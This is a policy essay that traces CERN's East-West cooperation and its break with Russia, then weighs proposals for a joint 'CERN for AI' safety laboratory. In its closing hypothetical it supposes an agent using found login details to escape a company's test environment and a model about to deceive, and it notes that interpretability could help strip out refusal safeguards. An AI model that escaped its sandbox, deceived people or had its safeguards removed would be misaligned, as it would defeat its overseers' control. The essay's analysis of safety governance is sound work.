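Scientists from the two sides probably first met in 1955, at a Geneva conference on peaceful uses of the atom. According to CERN's archivists, exchange visits were under discussion by 1957, but little happened until Nikolai Bogolyubov of JINR wrote to CERN in February 1959. Cornelis Bakker, then director general, replied that he strongly favoured the idea in principle, and consulted the member states before reporting to the council that December.

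The exchanges later extended to equipment. In July 1967 CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on a new accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, which was about to become the most powerful of its type in the world. CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) reports that CERN supplied equipment and expertise under the agreement. In return, CERN's physicists presumably wanted to work at energies they could not reach in Geneva. France had signed its own agreement with the Soviet authorities nine months earlier.

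Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto describe a growing exchange of people, equipment and knowledge among CERN, Dubna, Serpukhov and the American laboratory Fermilab up to the 1970s. The Soviet Union took part without joining CERN. Its agreements covered particular exchanges, so it had no vote at CERN, and CERN's members had no duty to share anything else. The cooperation continued after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. JINR, the Dubna laboratory, later helped build CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider.

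### The end of cooperation with Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most of this. In March, CERN's council suspended part of the relationship with JINR. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that each laboratory lost its observer status at the other, their scientists left each other's committees, and their joint conferences were cancelled. From June, CERN issued no new passes to people from Russian or Belarusian institutes.

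In December 2023 the council decided to let its agreements with the two countries expire the following year rather than breaking them. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023).

| Relationship | What happened |
|---|---|
| Belarusian institutes | Cooperation ended on 27 June 2024 |
| Russian institutes | Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024 |
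| JINR | Agreement kept, with the restrictions of March 2022 |
| Russian scientists at other institutes | Cooperation continued |

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN, several hundred of them affiliated with JINR, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases*. In September 2024, Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* reported that the decision to cut ties would affect fewer than 500 people, out of a worldwide community of about 17,000, and that around 90 had already moved to other laboratories. By late November fewer than 350 were left, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). The long notice evidently helped some of them stay in the field.

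Some researchers at CERN wanted to condemn the war, while others hoped that science could keep communication open. The exception for JINR is hard to defend on principle, because the institute is in Russia. It makes more sense legally, since JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN.

CERN's ban on military work did not prevent its break with Russia. The members objected to what the Russian government was doing elsewhere; nothing suggests that the physics had become more dangerous in 2022. They were willing to lose colleagues and funding over it, and they could end the cooperation fairly easily because Russia was only a partner. Under the convention, the council can expel a member only for failing to meet its obligations to CERN, so a member that started a war but paid its share would be harder to remove.

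### The conditions for a shared laboratory

CERN's history suggests seven conditions that someone could check in another field. The evidence is strongest for cost and subject.

- **Cost:** The main instrument costs more than any one member is willing to pay. At CERN, Britain was the only doubtful case, and it was slow to commit.
- **Subject:** Members can publish all the results without weakening their defences or helping their companies' competitors. High-energy physics met this condition in 1953, and fusion did not in 1958.
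- **A defined goal:** The planners can describe the instrument and estimate its price before governments commit themselves to building it.
- **Control of access:** The members can keep those who do not pay away from the instrument, even if everyone can read the results.
- **National secrets:** Members can join without opening their own sensitive programmes to each other.
- **The leading power:** The country that is ahead in the field, if it stays outside, gains something from the laboratory or at least does not obstruct it.
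- **The host:** Members do not expect the host country to use the laboratory for its own ends. The evidence for this condition is weak, because nobody knows whether CERN would have failed in Copenhagen.

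## Proposals for a joint Western AI safety laboratory

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, and GCSP, a security-policy centre there, credits him with proposing the idea first. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* dates another version to 2018, when a confederation of European AI laboratories began asking for publicly owned AI infrastructure and research. Many people have since used the phrase for very different plans.

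The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. A comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, sorts them into four kinds:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs
- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to make Europe competitive in computing
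- a joint project to build frontier models

The essay's author opposes the idea and drafted the comment with Anthropic's Claude, so this is only a rough guide to the catalogue. But other sources confirm that the plans differ widely. *We can prevent AI disaster* proposes one secure laboratory, called MAGIC, and a worldwide ban on anyone else training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Switzerland's ICAIN is also described as a CERN for AI, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but it is a decentralised network for sharing computing, data and experts. Supporters of a CERN for AI may therefore want anything from a single advanced laboratory for the whole world to a network with no new laboratory.

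Three designs cover most of the range of proposals. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European institution that would build its own models. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sketches a coalition of companies and countries that would eventually merge their most advanced work. Elliot Jones's essay in the Chatham House collection *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) considers a body for safety research only.

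| | European institution | Coalition | Safety laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Companies and countries, ideally led by the US | States |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | No budget given | Government contributions, no figure given |
| Computing | New data centres for about €25 billion | A growing share of members' own, then joint data centres | Its own data centres, no size given |
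| Frontier models | Builds its own | Members bring theirs | Labs grant access |
| Secrecy | Two security tiers | Public plans, secret model weights and algorithms | Open science, with controlled access to labs' models |
| Who decides | Member states, with votes partly weighted by money | Unsettled | Member states, with one vote each if it copies CERN |

### A European institution that builds models

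The European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The EU already has AI Factories, which provide computing for start-ups and academics, but it caps the computing investment in each at €400 million. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that this would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips. At that price, their €25 billion would buy roughly 310,000 chips. When they wrote in January 2025, companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000, so the institution would have been a serious competitor at first. It would have struggled to keep up, because AI chips last about four years and Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the European budget for three years.

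Each member state would have a seat on the governing board. Companies could advise the board but not vote. Universities and firms across Europe would do the less sensitive research, while work with dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks, would stay in a central facility with few outside contacts. The institution would publish its models' weights at first. As the models became more dangerous, it would license them to vetted companies and keep the riskiest on its own servers.

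The proposed legal form is a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that can include companies and countries outside the EU. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, has this form and was working ten months after the Commission proposed it. But by the end of 2023 it had hired only 36 people, partly because specialists were hard to find.

The member states would give up a lot of money, and most of them would not host the central facility. American labs would not have to open their models to anyone. The US government would only have to keep allowing the sale of chips, which it has a commercial reason to do. This makes the design easier to start than the other two, but it would do little for joint testing, because the most capable models would still belong to American companies.

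Safety is only part of the institution's purpose. It would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending for basic research, such as explaining how models work and making them reliable. A quarter of the whole budget would be €7.5 billion to €8.75 billion, many times AISI's budget. The rest could go to larger models, applications and hardware.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless the leaders paused. Petropoulos and colleagues had cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a newcomer with less money could catch up. A co-author of one "CERN for AI" proposal has since reported, in a comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, having moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading labs.

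### A coalition that merges frontier work

Brundage published his plan soon after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He wanted the coalition to work in this order, with some overlap:

1. Design and build chips and data centres that are secure against theft and sabotage.
2. Speed up safety research, let members attack each other's models to find faults, and agree on a plan for building more capable ones.
3. Pool computing and algorithms to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
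4. Distribute the benefits, including weaker versions of the models, around the world.

Security comes first because a laboratory that held all the participants' best ideas would be the most attractive target for theft. Pooling capabilities comes late because it is the most dangerous step. If the coalition got far ahead of everyone else, it could slow down when a safety problem proved hard, which a lab with close competitors cannot easily do.

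He wanted the United States to lead from the start. The other Five Eyes countries would help with security, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because chip production depends on them. Members would increase their commitments gradually. One company might offer 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on. Askell and colleagues recommend the same step-by-step approach to guard against cheating. But 1 percent of a large company's computing power is more than 1 percent of a small one's, so the members would still have to agree on what counts as matching.

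The labs would sacrifice more under this design than under the other two, because they would eventually give up the algorithms that keep them ahead. Brundage suggests they might agree in order to avoid harsh regulation or nationalisation, earn money from governments or gain prestige, or because they think it right. The threat of regulation is probably the strongest reason, but it has little force while Washington leaves safety to the companies. The government money would go mostly to chip makers, builders and energy suppliers. Brundage does not say how members would sell what they developed together, which is likely to be the first thing a lab's investors would ask. He expects the coalition to need special permission under antitrust law.

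The US government would gain a leading role and perhaps some protection against rivals' military AI, but it would have to share control. Brundage wanted many people to have a say over the coalition's models, even though the models would be in few places. He suggested requiring approval from a wide range of groups for the most serious decisions, and using a panel of randomly chosen citizens for some. He saw that without such safeguards, a member with a secret project might vote to slow the coalition down while its own project caught up. An administration that rejects a "new global governance structure" is unlikely to accept such limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more cautious version, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would start with a pilot project and expand depending on the results.

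Some lab leaders like the idea in principle. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that an interviewer at Davos in January asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. "I think so," he said, adding that he had always hoped the labs would collaborate scientifically as they approached AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities). But the question assumed that the other companies had already agreed, which is the hard part. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* says that a merger of the leading labs combined with a pause would be welcome, but much harder to achieve than founding a new institution.

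### A laboratory for safety research only

A joint body that does not build frontier models would not compete with any company's products. It could produce public benchmarks and auditing tools, which companies have little reason to fund, and compare models from several labs. CERN has legal immunities and direct government funding because it is an intergovernmental organisation. Chatham House thinks an AI body with the same status would be better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. An AI body could also grow faster than CERN did, because its owners could expand a data centre in stages using standard parts.

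Access is the main difficulty, because AI developers have made only voluntary promises to open their newest models to outsiders. Chatham House contrasts this with the aerospace industry, where companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. The EU could impose a similar duty through the AI Act, at least for models sold in Europe. Without one, the joint laboratory would often learn about a problem only after the developer had decided to publish it.

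Even with access, a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the leading labs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that this may not be worthwhile. Researchers inside a lab can study a model during training and may be able to stop a mistake, whereas those at a joint laboratory would probably see only the finished model, and only if the lab shared it.

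A lab might agree if several governments accepted one examination instead of each demanding its own. The bargain looks worse for the US government. American companies would supply most of the models, yet under CERN's rules the United States would have one vote, the same as the smallest member. It would also have to let foreigners work on those models. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have barred most of an international laboratory's staff from both models, so the laboratory would need an exemption from export controls before it hired anyone. In return, the United States would get more testing than CAISI can do on $10 million a year, but it can get much of that from AISI without joining.

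One way around the problem is to do research that does not require access to the models. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) proposes a body that would study whether companies' safety frameworks change their behaviour, how competition affects them and what went wrong after an incident. No lab could stop this work by refusing access, but such a body could not find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

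### Acting without the United States

The European institution is also a plan for middle powers, countries with some AI expertise but no frontier company. Petropoulos and colleagues chose Britain and Canada partly because both have well-resourced safety institutes, and saw "renewed American isolationism" as a reason for Britain and the EU to work together again. Others want to keep the project European. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for one large centre with long-term public funding and warn against diluting the CERN model.

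The EU has mostly put money into computing. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which aims to invest €200 billion in AI. MediaPost's *EU Commission Launches InvestAI Initiative, Urges Open-Source Approach* reported that this included a European fund of €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The €200 billion was a target that relied partly on private investors, so it does not show what the EU has spent. A laboratory also needs more than computing, and Petropoulos and colleagues complained that the smaller AI Factories had no targeted research strategy and no governance suited to dangerous systems.

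*The European Commission is playing with words*, an article on the news site Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* proposes turning RAISE, the EU's programme for AI in science, into an independent institution with a central hub, which would bring it closer to the think tank's original plan. But the full budget for the think tank's plan would equal a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund, according to its *EU needs a CERN moment*. Governments would have to find most of that money before they knew whether the institution could keep up.

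A group without the United States could still do useful safety work more cheaply. It could study models with public weights, combine AISI's testers with the EU's legal powers, and develop methods that American labs might later adopt. However, it could not force an American company to hand over an unreleased model. Its best source of leverage may be the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine required for advanced chip production. Uranium gave Britain similar leverage in 1947, bringing American officials back to negotiations. But withholding the machines would hurt allies as well as the United States, and nothing suggests that the Dutch government would do it to get a model tested.

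### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should stop discussing laboratories and create an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. The essay assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, so a new laboratory would give companies more findings but no stronger reason to act on them.

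One essay, by someone who helped draft a public appeal for international "red lines", proposes that governments first agree by treaty on what AI developers must never do, and then set up an agency to check compliance. The essay cites the EU AI Act, which became law before all its technical thresholds were settled. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for some form of international oversight. Even the Trump administration has accepted one kind of threshold. Under a June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency is to define a level of cyber capability and share the classified definition with developers.

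An inspectorate would in some ways require less of its members than a laboratory. It would not need their best researchers or a large computing budget, and AI companies would have to show their models to inspectors but not explain to competitors how to build them. The lab leaders' support is welcome, but only states can sign a treaty, and they would have to let outsiders judge their companies and accept the consequences. The United States refused to sign the much weaker declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and it did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

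Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* argued in 2023 that the nuclear comparison was distorting the debate about regulation. Inspectors can weigh uranium and could count AI chips, but they have no comparable way to measure what a model can do. An inspectorate would therefore need much of the research that a safety laboratory would produce. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* argues that the United States should put international research first, the reverse of the essay's order.

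The essay is persuasive about a laboratory that would mainly try to catch up with the leading labs, which might add another competitor without restraining the existing ones. It is less persuasive about a small laboratory that developed methods for inspectors. Such a laboratory could begin work before governments agreed on a treaty, which may take a long time. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis (*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*).

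### Which safety research is safe to share

Whoever founded a laboratory would have to decide what its members could work on together. Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic guide, though they wrote it for rivals such as the United States and China. They ask four things about any joint project:

- Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
- Could it help the other side catch up or get ahead?
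- Could it expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid?
- Could it give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

They then apply these criteria to four areas of research.

| Area | Main risk | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware, or a hidden flaw lets someone fake compliance | Check only agreed claims and develop the tools in public |
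| Protocols and good practice | A country or company shapes the rules to suit itself | Keep to common knowledge and avoid military subjects |
| Shared infrastructure | Members use it to build more capable or harmful systems | Add safeguards, or share only testing software |
| Evaluations | Test methods improve a rival's models or reveal secret knowledge | Choose less sensitive subjects and keep test data private |

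Verification works well because it confirms a claim that has already been made. If a lab gives inspectors a dataset and says it trained a model on it, they need a way to check that statement, but they do not need to work out for themselves what the lab used. The Open Skies Treaty followed the same principle. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others could see.

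Evaluations are riskier because a good test has to bring out the best a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. This helped both testers and developers, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to create that ability, by showing whether each new version is better than the last.

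Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification mechanisms and shared protocols look most suitable for cooperation, but they did not measure how often such projects had leaked anything. They also chose not to compare the benefits, so cooperation in a low-risk area could achieve little. Verification is probably not such an area, since labs and states need it before they can rely on each other's promises.

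Some of the risks, especially sabotage, are smaller between allies. Allies with secure channels, such as the Five Eyes, can also share evaluations much more easily, as the joint British and American tests of unreleased models in 2024 showed. But an ally can still lose a secret to a spy, as Britain did through Klaus Fuchs, so each additional partner adds some danger. Dual use also remains a problem, as does the worry about helping a rival catch up, although between allies that worry mostly concerns companies.

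### What a lab would reveal

Suppose an American AI company formed a joint safety laboratory with several allied governments and two competitors, and brought three contributions. The first is an interpretability method, which explains what happens inside a model and can detect when it is about to deceive someone. The second is a test of whether a model can help a user grow a dangerous virus. The third is a report on an agent that used login details it had found to escape the company's test environment.

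| Contribution | Share with all members | Share only with security-cleared government staff | Keep inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability method | The procedure and code, demonstrated on a public model | Ways to use it to remove safeguards | Recordings from inside the newest model |
| Virus test | Its aim, format and statistical rules | The questions, the marking guide and the newest model's result | Elicitation techniques that would improve a product |
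| Incident report | What happened, why and what others should check | Details of the flaw until the lab has fixed it | Customers' data and launch plans |

The interpretability method is the easiest to share. Chatham House notes that such research may not need the latest models, so the lab could demonstrate its method on one that anybody can download. Competitors would learn how the method works but nothing about the lab's products. Recordings of its newest model's internal activity would be riskier to share because they could reveal the model's size and structure. If researchers needed to test the method on that model, they could visit the lab or use a restricted connection, as Brundage suggests. The method could still be misused, because someone who can find the part of a model that makes it refuse harmful requests may be able to remove it.

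The questions in the virus test are themselves dangerous because they show which steps experts consider difficult, and the marking guide explains how to do them. Competitors could still use the test without reading it. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. These would let the test's owner keep the questions secret and, ideally, let the model's owner keep its weights secret. Competitors could also learn from an unreleased model's result how capable the lab's next product is, so the lab might share the result only with governments.

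A lab's lawyers might resist sharing incident reports most, even though these would do the least to help anyone build a better model. Customers could read a report as a warning about the product, and plaintiffs could use it as evidence. Members would need a common definition of an incident and rules on who must be told and when. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations removes a plant's name before sharing a lesson, which works fairly well in an industry with dozens of plants. Only five American labs are at or near the frontier, so competitors could often guess which one wrote a report. The laboratory could hide the source better by publishing several incidents together every few months, but that would be too slow for a flaw that attackers could already exploit.
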